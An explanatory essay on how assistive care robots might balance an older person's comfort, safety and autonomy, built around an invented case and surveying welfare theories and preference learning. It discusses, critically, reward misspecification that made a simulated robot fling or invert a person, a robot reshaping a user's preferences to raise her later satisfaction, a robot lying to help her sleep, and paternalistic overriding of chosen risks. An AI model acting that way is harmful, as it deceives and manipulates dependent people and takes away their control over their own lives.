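# How a robot could judge what is best for a person when comfort, safety and autonomy conflict

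## The problem and the case used throughout

An assistive robot supports a person's daily living with physical help, reminders, monitoring or company. Many users are old or disabled, and they live in their own homes or in care homes. The robot has to act on some view of what is good for the person it helps, but the things that seem good for her often conflict. She may be most comfortable in her chair, steadiest with someone holding her arm, and most in control of her life when left alone. Philosophers use the word welfare, or wellbeing, for how well a person's life goes for that person, and they disagree about what it consists of. Robot designers have to take a side in this disagreement, often without knowing it exists.

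### What assistive robots can do in late 2026

*Robots in the Care of Older People* (Austrian Bioethics Commission, 2018) sorts care robots by whether they help with everyday activities, monitor behaviour or health, or provide company. The robots now on sale or on trial are much better at talking, rolling around and carrying things than at handling hot water or a human body.

Prompting is the most modest of these jobs and already works in at least one home. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting with a couple in Durham. Several times a day it reminds Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. The Broca hospital in Paris is trying out three robots with older patients: NAO, a small humanoid that sets memory and language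 exercises; Paro, a robotic seal; and Miroki, a robot for conversation. *Francia prueba robots e IA para acompañar a personas con alzhéimer* (Infobae, 2026) reports reactions ranging from interest to refusal. One 72-year-old patient said she was not worried but preferred human contact.

Robots in care homes also carry laundry and meals around the building and bring residents to physiotherapy, as the Slovenian newspaper Delo reported in *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline*. Anything that needs a delicate grip is harder. The D1, a wheeled humanoid from the Japanese firm Zeals, is 129 centimetres tall and can lift 5 kilograms with each arm, according to Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026). In a Tokyo care home, it understood spoken instructions and handed things over without trouble. But in several failed attempts to pour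 from a glass jug, its arm shook and spilled the liquid, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 in *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁*.

Robots have had mixed results in private homes, which are less orderly than care homes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, grades robots on concrete tasks. Navigation was the most mature skill, laboratories had shown most of what laundry folding and bedroom tidying need, and cooking a simple meal got the lowest of the five grades. Since then the Californian company Figure has sent a humanoid into 30 homes it had never seen, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The company says it finished the whole task in 56% of trials, but Gulf News noted in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that nobody has independently reviewed this result. NEO, a home humanoid from the firm 1X, can do only basic chores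 by itself at first, and cooking is blocked altogether. A member of staff guides it remotely through tasks it has not learned. SMARTmania, in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, recalled an early press test in which NEO, steered throughout by a person in a virtual-reality headset, needed more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

Robotic work on the human body has advanced furthest in clinics and laboratories. The Dynamic Robotic Balance Assistant, described in *DRBA* (2026), is built to follow a walking patient with an arm at the pelvis and to give support only when the patient needs it. People took longer steps and walked faster when training with it than when training with a therapist. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) studied a humanoid that touches older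 people while it guides them. In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2026), a robot took 81 older adults through standard tests of frailty and fall risk, and its timings agreed closely with the reference measurements on most tests. It agreed less closely with the therapist on the overall score of one test battery, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

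Robots cannot yet lift a whole person without a carer's help. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer by a humanoid without human intervention, but the passenger was a 15-kilogram mannequin, and some attempts failed. Holding a 50-kilogram person would require about 375 newton-metres of turning force from each of the robot's shoulder motors, which are rated for 220. Emergency help from robots is at a similarly early stage. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) reports 105 automated trials and 25 staged physical trials of a four-legged companion robot that responds when its owner may be in trouble. One researcher performed all the physical trials.

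### Comfort, safety, autonomy and independence

Comfort is ease of body and mind, including warmth, rest, and freedom from pain and worry. It is part of felt wellbeing, which is how good or bad a person's experiences feel to them. Safety is a low chance of injury. Autonomy means setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them. Independence means being able to carry out one's choices without another person's help or permission.

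Any two of these can conflict. *From Companion to Guardian* mentions that older people sometimes leave off fall-detection sensors because they are uncomfortable, which puts comfort in conflict with safety. Comfort would conflict with autonomy if a woman wanted to exercise through an ache so that she could climb her daughter's stairs by the spring, and a robot eased off whenever she winced. She would stay comfortable, but the robot would have taken away her choice to work towards that goal. Comfort can also conflict with independence. If a man with stiff fingers needed twenty irritating minutes to button his shirt, a robot that always did it for him would spare him the irritation, but he would eventually lose the ability to do it himself.

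Safety and autonomy conflict when a robot keeps the balcony door locked on an icy morning and its owner wants to go out and feed the birds. A rule that he may shower only while a carer is in the next room puts his safety in conflict with his independence. It makes him less likely to lie on the floor unnoticed, but he can wash only when a carer has time.

A person can give up some independence without losing autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse because people who lose one often lose the other. For example, a woman who could still cook her own lunch may decide to let the robot do it to save her strength for choir practice. The decision is entirely hers, but she then relies on a machine for lunch. Some people would not count this as a loss. The Bioethics Commission cites a project in which older women cared more about interdependence than independence, and wanted to be active partners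 in their relationships with their carers.

### Two senses of safety

"Safety" can also mean two different things: that the robot doesn't injure the person (safety from the robot), or that it keeps her from risks she has chosen to take (protection from chosen risks).

Engineers usually focus on keeping people safe from the robot. ABC News raised the danger that a humanoid can trip and fall on a person with limited mobility who cannot get out of its way. Miller and colleagues point out that when a typical neural network controls a robot, there is no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't cause an unsafe movement. They look to touch sensing over the whole body and to limits on force. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) want regulators to treat cybersecurity and mental health as part of safety, along with physical contact. People disagree about how much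 safety is enough and who should pay for it, but hardly anyone wants less of it for its own sake.

Protection from chosen risks is different, because the person may not want it. The Bioethics Commission discusses examples from the researchers Sharkey and Sharkey: a robot switches off a forgotten hot plate, stops an older person from climbing on a shaky chair, or prevents her from pouring a third glass of wine. The Commission thinks the first two might seem reasonable and the wine more doubtful. Sorting the examples by whether the person chose the risk groups the chair with the wine instead. Someone who has forgotten the hot plate has not chosen a risk, so the robot corrects an oversight. Someone who climbs on the chair or pours the wine may know what she is doing, and then stopping her is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Commission's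 own test is whether she has agreed to the restriction and can change it.

Better engineering will not settle when a robot should protect a person from risks she has chosen. Even a robot arm that could never bruise anyone would need a rule for when to take hold of a person who has not asked for it. The two senses of safety can also conflict, since a robot that always stays two metres away so that it cannot fall on her is too far away to catch her.

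### Mrs Lind's tea

The following case and all the numbers used with it are invented. Mrs Lind is 84 and lives at home with an assistive robot. She is unsteady on her feet, but she can understand this decision, weigh it and say what she has decided. One night she wants to walk to the kitchen without her walking frame and make herself a cup of tea. The robot can let her walk alone, walk beside her holding her arm, or fetch the tea while she stays seated.

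| | Let her walk alone | Walk beside her, holding her arm | Fetch the tea while she stays seated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Some effort, a cold hallway | Steadier, though she may dislike the grip | Warm and at rest |
| Safety from the robot | Almost nothing can go wrong | The robot could trip her or fall on her | It could spill hot tea on her |
| Protection from chosen risks | None | She is less likely to fall | She does not walk, so she cannot fall on the way |
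| Autonomy | She does what she decided to do | Intact if she accepts the arm | Overruled, unless she agrees |
| Independence | Complete | She walks, with help | She gets her tea only through the robot |

No option is best in every row, so counting rows will not show which one to choose. In the last column, the robot would bring Mrs Lind tea, but she wanted to make it. Whether this gives her what she wants depends on whether she also wanted to walk and use the kettle herself. The case also leaves open how well she knows her own chance of falling.

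The robot in the case is more capable than the ones on sale. It can hold an arm firmly and gently, boil water and carry a full cup. Leaving her alone is the only one of the three options that every existing robot can manage, and fetching the tea may well be the hardest. If the robot shook like the D1, fetching the tea would carry a risk of scalding, even though it seems cautious.

### Why the robot needs a criterion

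When Mrs Lind stands up, the robot will take one of the three options even if nobody has given it a view about her good or a criterion, that is, a standard for ranking those options. If it keeps still, it lets her walk alone. If it is set to offer its arm on every walk, it will offer its arm, and if it has a rule against walks after ten in the evening, it will tell her to sit down and will fetch the tea itself. Each of these default settings ranks the options, whether or not anyone chose the ranking on purpose.

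An experiment in simulation shows what can happen when a designer leaves something out of a robot's reward. Miller and colleagues trained their robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and keeps those that earn a higher numerical reward. For comparison, they trained a simpler version whose reward for the carrying depended only on how close the person got to the wheelchair. They ran this training five times, with the wheelchair some way off and an obstacle in between. The robot succeeded in only one run. In another it carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, in two it launched the person into the air, and in the remaining run it spun the person through a full circle.

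Nobody had asked for these failures, but the simpler version's reward gave no weight to how the person was carried, which is itself a judgement about comfort. In the team's own method, comfort affected the robot's behaviour only because they designed for it. They withheld the reward for carrying unless the robot's arms stayed close to the body, and they chose the points of contact to make the transfer more comfortable. The simpler version also had less information about where the robot's body was relative to the person's, so the reward may not explain all of the failures.

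Other defaults are deliberate and much gentler. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) divides patients into four levels of mobility. Patients at the highest level can stand up unaided, so the robot gives them no help in ordinary movement and follows them only to catch them if they fall. This default puts strength above ease by making patients use their own muscles and balance. Stretch 4, in the Marquis home, asks "Do you want to exercise now?" and waits for a yes or a no. Brian Marquis makes that decision, but somebody else has chosen when the robot asks and that the question is about exercise.

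The Bioethics Commission reports the view that building moral judgement into machines is problematic unless one takes machines to be moral agents, and adds that any such rules would be enormously simplified. They surely would be, which is a good reason to keep them open to inspection and let Mrs Lind change them. Explicit rules are still worth having, because a robot without them follows implicit ones, which are likely to be even cruder and harder for her to find.

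Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about what makes a person's life go well, and each suggests a different criterion for the robot to use. On preference-satisfaction theories, a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. On theories of felt wellbeing, it consists in how good or bad her experiences feel to her, comfort included. On objective-good theories, some things, such as health or friendship, benefit her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Someone could accept any of these theories of what is good for Mrs Lind and still think that she is entitled to make a choice that is bad for her.

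## Doing what the person prefers

The most obvious criterion for an assistive robot is to do what its owner wants. This criterion rests on the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which many philosophers state in terms of desires instead of preferences. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the basic version, on which getting what she wants is good in itself for a person and not getting it is bad in itself, and the stronger the desire, the better or worse it is for her. She need not feel satisfied, or even know she got what she wanted. If Mrs Lind wants her son to get home safely, his safe arrival is good for her even while she is still lying awake worrying.

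Most defenders of the theory count only what a person wants for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, someone wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Likewise, if the robot fetches Mrs Lind's tea, that serves her fully only when she wants to walk and boil the kettle just to get the tea. The robot cannot tell from "I'm going to make some tea" whether she also wants to do those things for their own sake.

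### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. An informed preference is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. These can differ. Mrs Lind may have promised her daughter that she will use the walking frame at night, but most nights she leaves it beside the bed. If she knew that she had stumbled on the hall rug three times that month, she might prefer to take the frame or to get rid of the rug.

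In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones, which a person would have only with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. He thinks theories based on ideal preferences are untenable. His own version requires accurate information and considered judgement, both of which are matters of degree, and the amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice. A robot could apply this standard by telling Mrs Lind about the rug, even though it cannot tell her everything about falls. Because she can decide for herself, the robot does not have to guess what she would then say, as carers must when they use substituted judgement for someone who can no longer decide.

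### The case for preferences

Mrs Lind may care more about making her own tea than about anything else that day, while her neighbour would be glad never to make it again. On the preference theory, having the robot bring tea is good for the neighbour but not for Mrs Lind. The robot's designer can accept this without deciding whether making tea is part of a good life, because the theory doesn't need a list of things that are good for people regardless of what they prefer.

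Heathwood also reports the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that anyone could benefit Mrs Lind by giving her things that will never appeal to her. Defenders of objective goods can answer that friendship is good for everybody, but the preference theory can explain why it seems so, since nearly everybody wants friends. If a rare person truly has no interest in friendship, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that it does nothing for her as that it benefits her anyway.

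People also want things that are bad for them, and sometimes they know it. The philosopher Robert Adams points out that someone may give up her own good for another person or for an ideal. Suppose Mrs Lind refuses to let the robot ring her daughter at night, because her daughter needs the sleep. Carrying out that wish may be right without being good for Mrs Lind. Counting only desires about the person's own life would exclude too much, since many parents benefit when their children flourish. Heathwood suggests counting only what truly appeals to the person. On this view, Mrs Lind benefits if she delights in the thought of her daughter sleeping soundly, but not if she refuses the call only out of duty.

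Some economists and philosophers instead treat preferences merely as evidence of welfare. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferences are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and judge well what is good for them. Fumagalli objects that nobody can tell whether this evidence is reliable without a theory of welfare. If Mrs Lind's preference is only evidence, a robot can weigh other evidence against it, but if her life goes well by her getting what she prefers, a robot that overrides her informed preference makes her worse off by definition.

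### Mistaken beliefs

The most familiar objection to the theory is that people can want things that are bad for them because they don't know the relevant facts. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy his desire and make him ill. The usual remedy is to count informed preferences instead, meaning those he would have if he knew the facts. He would probably not want the pie if he knew about his allergy.

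Judging what is good for a person by what she would want if fully informed also has problems. The philosopher James Griffin observed that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. So some theorists ask what a fully informed version of the person would want for the person as she is. But the informed version might look down on her ignorant self and wish her ill. If the theorist stipulates that the informed version wants only what is good for the actual person, the account becomes circular, because what is good for her is what it was meant to explain.

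Heathwood prefers to leave the theory unchanged. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so the theory already implies that the man is worse off overall. Similarly, a broken hip would frustrate most of Mrs Lind's desires for months, so even a robot that served only her actual desires would have a reason to take falls into account. It would have to weigh her later desires as well as tonight's, and also count her willingness to run a small risk as one of her preferences.

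Critics also doubt that anyone can work out a person's informed preferences. The economist Robert Sugden calls the idea a mirage. Fumagalli replies that economists often do work them out, and cites a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices vary with the wording or the setting, the rule does not rank the two options, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake.

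Suppose Mrs Lind takes the robot's arm when it asks "Shall I come with you?" but refuses when it tells her she might fall. The rule would not rank accepting its arm above or below walking alone. If she refused only because she had forgotten what the robot told her a minute earlier, that the hall floor was wet, the rule could allow the robot to disregard that refusal. Bernheim concedes that his approach may not settle much where inconsistent choices are pervasive, so it would give a robot the least guidance about users whose choices vary most.

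### Preferences that adapt or change

A person who cannot get what she wants may stop wanting it. Heathwood notes that she then has everything she wants, but that this seems an unfortunate way to satisfy her preferences, and the preference theory may be unable to explain why. For example, a care-home resident whose carers never have time to take her into the garden might stop asking after a year. A robot that went by her preferences would then leave her indoors. Better information might not change what she prefers, because she already knows what a garden is.

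A defender could reply that she formed this preference when she had no real way to get to the garden. Now that the robot can take her, it could offer on several fine days and accept her answer if she still declined. This seems right but incomplete, because she may have lost her confidence along with her desire to go. Still, it would be a mistake to discount every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A woman of 84 who has stopped wanting to ski and started to enjoy watching birds has adapted too, and her new preference doesn't need correcting.

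Preferences also change without any deprivation. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then dreading it when the day comes. It seems best for him to stay on the ground, so perhaps only present desires count. But if he would regret that choice for years, perhaps he should jump. Similarly, Mrs Lind might tell the robot at noon to insist on the frame that night, then tell it at midnight to leave her alone. The bare theory does not settle which preference the robot should follow.

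Derek Parfit devised a harder case, in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and he will always supply it. If a good life is one with the largest sum of satisfied desires, you should accept, yet few people would. Parfit concluded that only a person's desires about her life as a whole should count. Others would count only the desires that she wants to have, although this seems to leave out people who never reflect on their desires. Heathwood's distinction also helps here, because the addict feels driven to take the drug but it may hold no real appeal for him.

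### Learning preferences from behaviour

To do what a person prefers, a robot needs information about their preferences. A common technique for getting it is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function (a numerical scoring of outcomes or actions) that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

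People make mistakes, so the program needs some allowance for error. The most common choice, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is a model of noisy choice:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The probability that a person takes an action grows exponentially with its expected value to her. The number β (beta) measures how reliably she chooses what she values. She chooses at random when β is 0, and her probability of picking the best option approaches 1 as β rises towards infinity.

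Suppose the robot offers Mrs Lind her walking frame and she refuses it. Refusing is worth +1 to her if she minds the frame more than the risk of falling, and −1 if she minds the risk more. Accepting is worth 0 either way. The robot starts by treating these two possibilities as equally likely. With β = 1, the model gives her a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, of refusing if she minds the frame more, and 0.27 if she minds the risk more. One refusal therefore raises the probability that she minds the frame more from 0.5 to 0.73. A second raises it to 0.88, because each refusal multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

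| Probability that she minds the frame more | After one refusal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 (she chooses more reliably) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| β = 0 (she chooses at random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = −1 (she tends to choose what she values less) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The robot learns nothing from the refusals at β = 0, and at β = −1 it learns the opposite of what it would learn at β = 1.

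In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this kind of learning as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. The person and the robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to help her while still learning what she wants, so it has a reason to take account of what she does. After one refusal at β = 1, leaving the frame behind has an expected value of 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−1), or 0.46. Pressing her to take it has an expected value of 0, so the robot estimates that accepting her refusal is better. It might learn more by asking her a question than from another refusal.

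This deference depends on the robot remaining unsure, and the simple model can make it sure too quickly. After ten refusals at β = 1, the robot would assign a probability above 0.9999 to Mrs Lind minding the frame more. The model treats each refusal as independent evidence, but if she refused every time because she falsely believed the frame had a loose wheel, all ten refusals would reflect the same mistake. If she then changed her mind and took the frame, the robot's estimate would hardly move.

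### What behaviour leaves open

According to the rows of the table for β = 1 and β = −1, a woman who minds the frame more and chooses fairly well will refuse it with probability 0.73, as will a woman who minds the risk more but systematically chooses against her own values. The formula contains only the product of β and value, so the robot cannot distinguish the two women by their refusals, however many it observes. It also cannot distinguish a strong dislike that a woman acts on erratically from a mild one that she acts on reliably.

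Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone does not reveal what she values. They divide the source of her behaviour into a reward function, which represents her values, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit, because there is always a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward. Whatever a robot does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

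Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and some absurd explanations are very short. Mrs Lind might value nothing and just do what she does, she might value exactly the actions she takes and so never make a mistake, or she might hate all her actions and always pick the worst. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, from informal arguments, that a realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify how much habit, fear and tiredness affect her, and in which situations. Even then, reversing both her values and her planner in the realistic account gives another of about the same length that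 fits her behaviour equally well.

People can work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to do this they must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, they assume that people rarely aim at the opposite of what they value, and that a woman who falls in the hallway did not want to fall. A designer has to build assumptions like these into the robot, because it cannot learn them from observation alone.

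Talking to Mrs Lind helps a good deal. If she says "I know I might fall, and I can't bear that frame", she gives a reason that her refusals alone did not reveal. The robot still has to assume that she means what she says and judges her own situation fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

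Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a robot could work out much of what a person prefers by assuming that apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited time and attention. Mrs Lind may leave the frame behind at midnight because following a habit is easier than thinking the matter through. The robot would then give more weight to decisions she made after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and judged them extremely difficult to put into practice. The proposal looks promising for habits and haste, which affect how quickly someone decides. It would help less if Mrs Lind had thought at length and still held a mistaken belief.

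### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue more broadly against making preferences the target of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act in line with people's values. In their view, preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. A preference alone only ranks one option above another. Two women might refuse the frame equally often, one because it makes her feel frail and the other because it catches on the rug. A robot could learn the same preference from both and still not know that moving the rug would change only one woman's mind.

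A person may also have no ranking of some options for the robot to learn. She can find two options good in such different ways that she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. If Mrs Lind were exactly indifferent between walking alone and taking the robot's arm, a slightly warmer hallway would make her prefer walking alone. But it might not if independence and steadiness were too different for her to compare. Giving each option a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

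Preferences also generalize poorly from one situation to another. When people rate a machine's performance, they usually judge how well it did a particular task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single numerical reward can work for bounded jobs such as buying groceries, where people trade quality against cost fairly easily, but they deny that it can guide an assistant through someone's whole life.

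Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that such an assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It would not assume that it knows what the person wants. When a choice was hard, it would help her understand her options without pretending to know which was best. It would also respect other people and pay attention to her values, which can take priority over an immediate request. If Mrs Lind values staying out of hospital above almost everything else, an assistant that put her values first might try to stop her walking alone, even though respecting her autonomy would mean letting her go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to settle such cases. They want society to work out the standards, and they accept that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so the difficulties of inferring them remain.

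Philosophers and economists have similarly argued about whether to replace preferences with something more fundamental, such as a person's deepest desires. Fumagalli's 2025 paper defends preferences. He argues that desires can be vague and that people disagree about which ones are fundamental, so it is better to refine preferences than to abandon them. He is writing about theories of welfare, not machines, so one can agree with both him and much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say. Mrs Lind's welfare might consist in getting what she would prefer if well informed, but a robot that single-mindedly maximised its own estimate of those preferences would still make a poor assistant.

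### Robots that change what people want

All these methods assume the person already has preferences for the robot to find. A robot that lives with someone for years can also change those preferences, and it may have an incentive to do so.

Suppose walking to the kitchen is worth 2 a night to Mrs Lind at first, and fetched tea is worth 0. If the robot fetches the tea for 30 nights, she loses the habit of walking and comes to like being waited on, so fetched tea is worth 3 a night from then on. Over 180 nights, letting her walk gives a total of 360. Fetching gives 0 for the first 30 nights and 3 for each of the other 150, for a total of 450. A robot that maximised her total satisfaction would fetch the tea from the start and ignore her complaints in the first month. The whole plan is worth nothing by the preferences she began with. Parfit's drug works in the same way, though no one in Mrs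 Lind's house has to intend the change in her preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a mathematical framework for such cases. Models of a machine's decisions usually score every step with one fixed reward function. In this framework, a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the machine does, so the same event may score well by one version of her preferences and badly by another. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment, each of which may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be practical. This is a serious difficulty for care robots because they are meant to influence people in some ways. For example, a robot that avoided all influence on what people want could not encourage anyone to exercise.

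Designers therefore need a way to tell good influence from bad. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates a person when it steers her into situations where she chooses badly by her own standards. A robot that waited until Mrs Lind was exhausted to ask about the frame would be a clear example. But applying this test requires knowing her standards, which her behaviour alone does not reveal. The test is also unclear in the case of the fetched tea, where the standards themselves change.

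*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats changes in preference as the main subject of alignment. It reviews evidence that people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values, and that ordinary interaction shapes them. Even measuring a preference can alter it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear the survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. After making a choice, people also tend to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially when their preference was already weak. So if Mrs Lind refuses the frame once on a whim, refusing it may make her like it less, and a robot that kept offering it would partly create the dislike it was trying to measure.

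Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to avoid manipulation and to keep a person's changing preferences coherent, grounded in fact and acceptable to her on reflection. They also want the systems' influence to leave her more capable. These standards can conflict. After the robot has fetched her tea for six months, Mrs Lind might think it over and sincerely say that she likes things as they are, although she can no longer manage the walk. Someone would have to decide whether her approval or her lost ability matters more, preferably before the robot starts fetching the tea. The robot could also keep offering to walk with her every few nights, so that she doesn't lose the ability before deciding whether she wants to keep it.

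## Promoting comfort, health and other parts of wellbeing

A robot could also try to do what is good for Mrs Lind without using her preferences as the standard. If felt wellbeing is what matters, it should do whatever leaves her feeling best. If objective goods matter, it should look after things such as her health and friendships, even on days when she takes no interest in them. Either way, it needs something to measure, and the measures now available would lead to different decisions about her tea.

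### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonism is the view that felt wellbeing is the only thing that is good for a person in itself. Pleasant experiences make her life go better, unpleasant ones make it go worse, and anything else matters only through the experiences it leads to. Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly, to include contentment, interest and relief as well as bodily enjoyment. When Mrs Lind's son gets home safely, a preference theorist counts his arrival as good for her straight away, but a hedonist counts only the relief she feels when he rings. Parfit's addict is also an easy case for hedonists. He gets the dose he wants every morning but no pleasure from it, so they conclude that it does him no good.

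In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people say they would not plug in for life. Nozick concluded that we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them.

A care robot could offer a small version of this machine. Suppose Mrs Lind's son has not rung and, to help her sleep, the robot tells her that he is safely home. If he turns out to be fine and she never learns of the lie, the hedonist has to say that the lie was good for her.

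Hedonists can reply that people may refuse the machine because they fear it will break down or because they have families to look after, and that neither reason bears on how good life inside it would be for them. People may also just dislike giving up the life they have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been in the machine all along, many said they would rather stay. A hedonist can also say that the lie benefited Mrs Lind and still condemn it, because a robot that lies will sooner or later lose her trust.

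These replies weaken Nozick's argument but don't refute it. Suppose one woman has loyal friends and another has friends who mock her behind her back, but the two women's experiences feel the same. Hedonists must say that both lives go equally well, which most people find hard to accept. A designer doesn't have to settle whether hedonism is true, though, because felt wellbeing matters to some degree on almost every theory of welfare, so the robot needs a way to estimate it in any case.

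### What a robot can measure

The simplest method is to ask the person. In a study of touch during walking guidance, Leven and colleagues had 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88 walk with a robot in four ways: without contact, holding its wrist, arm in arm, and resting a forearm on the robot's forearm. After each walk, they rated the experience out of 10. Resting a forearm on the robot scored 8.9 on average, walking without contact 8.6, and walking arm in arm 7.4. So whether Mrs Lind likes having the robot beside her may depend on how it offers its arm.

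Every participant also gave the lowest possible score for tension when resting a forearm on the robot. However, sensors on their hands recorded larger momentary rises in skin conductance with forearm contact than without it. Skin conducts electricity better when the sweat glands are active, and researchers often treat this as a sign of stress. The difference was significant only when compared with sitting still, not with walking without the robot. Average heart rate rose from 78.3 to 79.0 beats a minute, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

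A sensor that measures sweat probably responds to several things at once, so its readings aren't a direct measure of discomfort. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), people's skin conductance peaked when they touched a robot gently, yet they described the robot as comforting, and a stress index based on their heartbeats was lower than when they did not touch it. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) reports that people's skin conductance rose with the temperature while they did a tracing task with a robot. Their reported comfort with the conditions was not significantly related to their speed or accuracy, so a robot also can't conclude from Mrs Lind's steady walking that the cold hallway doesn't bother her.

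Cameras may not solve this, because faces are hard to read. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenged the common assumption that facial movements show what a person feels. They reviewed more than 1,000 findings and estimated that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. *Darwin Was Wrong* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures. People also scowl when they are concentrating, as Mrs Lind might while crossing the hall.

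Expressions are more informative about groups than about individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that people's expressions while watching 2,185 videos, taken together, predicted the average experience of each video very well. Individuals varied a great deal, however, and a home robot looks after one person. It could learn that person's particular expressions over time, but only if it could see them clearly. Leven and colleagues had to discard their facial recordings because the light was uneven and the participants kept looking down.

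Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, tried to judge people's comfort from their eyes. Nineteen adults aged 22 to 35 chatted with Ameca, a humanoid 187 centimetres tall, at four distances from 2 metres down to half a metre, while glasses tracked their gaze and pupils. The researchers chose to count a session as comfortable if the person rated it at least 8 out of 10, whereas an earlier study of conversations between people had counted only a 10. Their best program classified 67% of the sessions correctly, but the published scores imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 64% of the time.

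What people say is therefore the best evidence of how they feel, although they may be polite, forgetful or unable to answer. If Mrs Lind winces or her skin conductance jumps, a robot could sensibly ask her whether its grip is too tight, but it should not use either sign to overrule her answer.

### Comfort and efficiency at the dinner table

Some designers skip these signals and write a definition of comfort into the robot's software. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021) did this for a robot arm that feeds people with a fork. The arm can bring a carrot to someone's mouth along many paths. Some pass too close to the face, while others deliver only the tip of the carrot. The team scored each path for discomfort and inefficiency, and had the robot search for one that scored low on both.

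They based the discomfort cost on personal space. They imagined a cone that is narrow at the mouth and widens away from it, and penalised any part of the arm, fork or food outside it. Leaving aside differences of direction, the cost at a single point is:

discomfort = 1 − exp(−α × d² / z²)

Here z is the distance out from the mouth, d is the distance from a line running straight out of it, and α sets how fast the cost rises. With α = 1, a point 10 centimetres from that line has a cost of 0.06 when it is 40 centimetres out, but 0.63 when it is only 10 centimetres out. The full version penalises points above the mouth more than points below it, because people dislike having things in front of their eyes.

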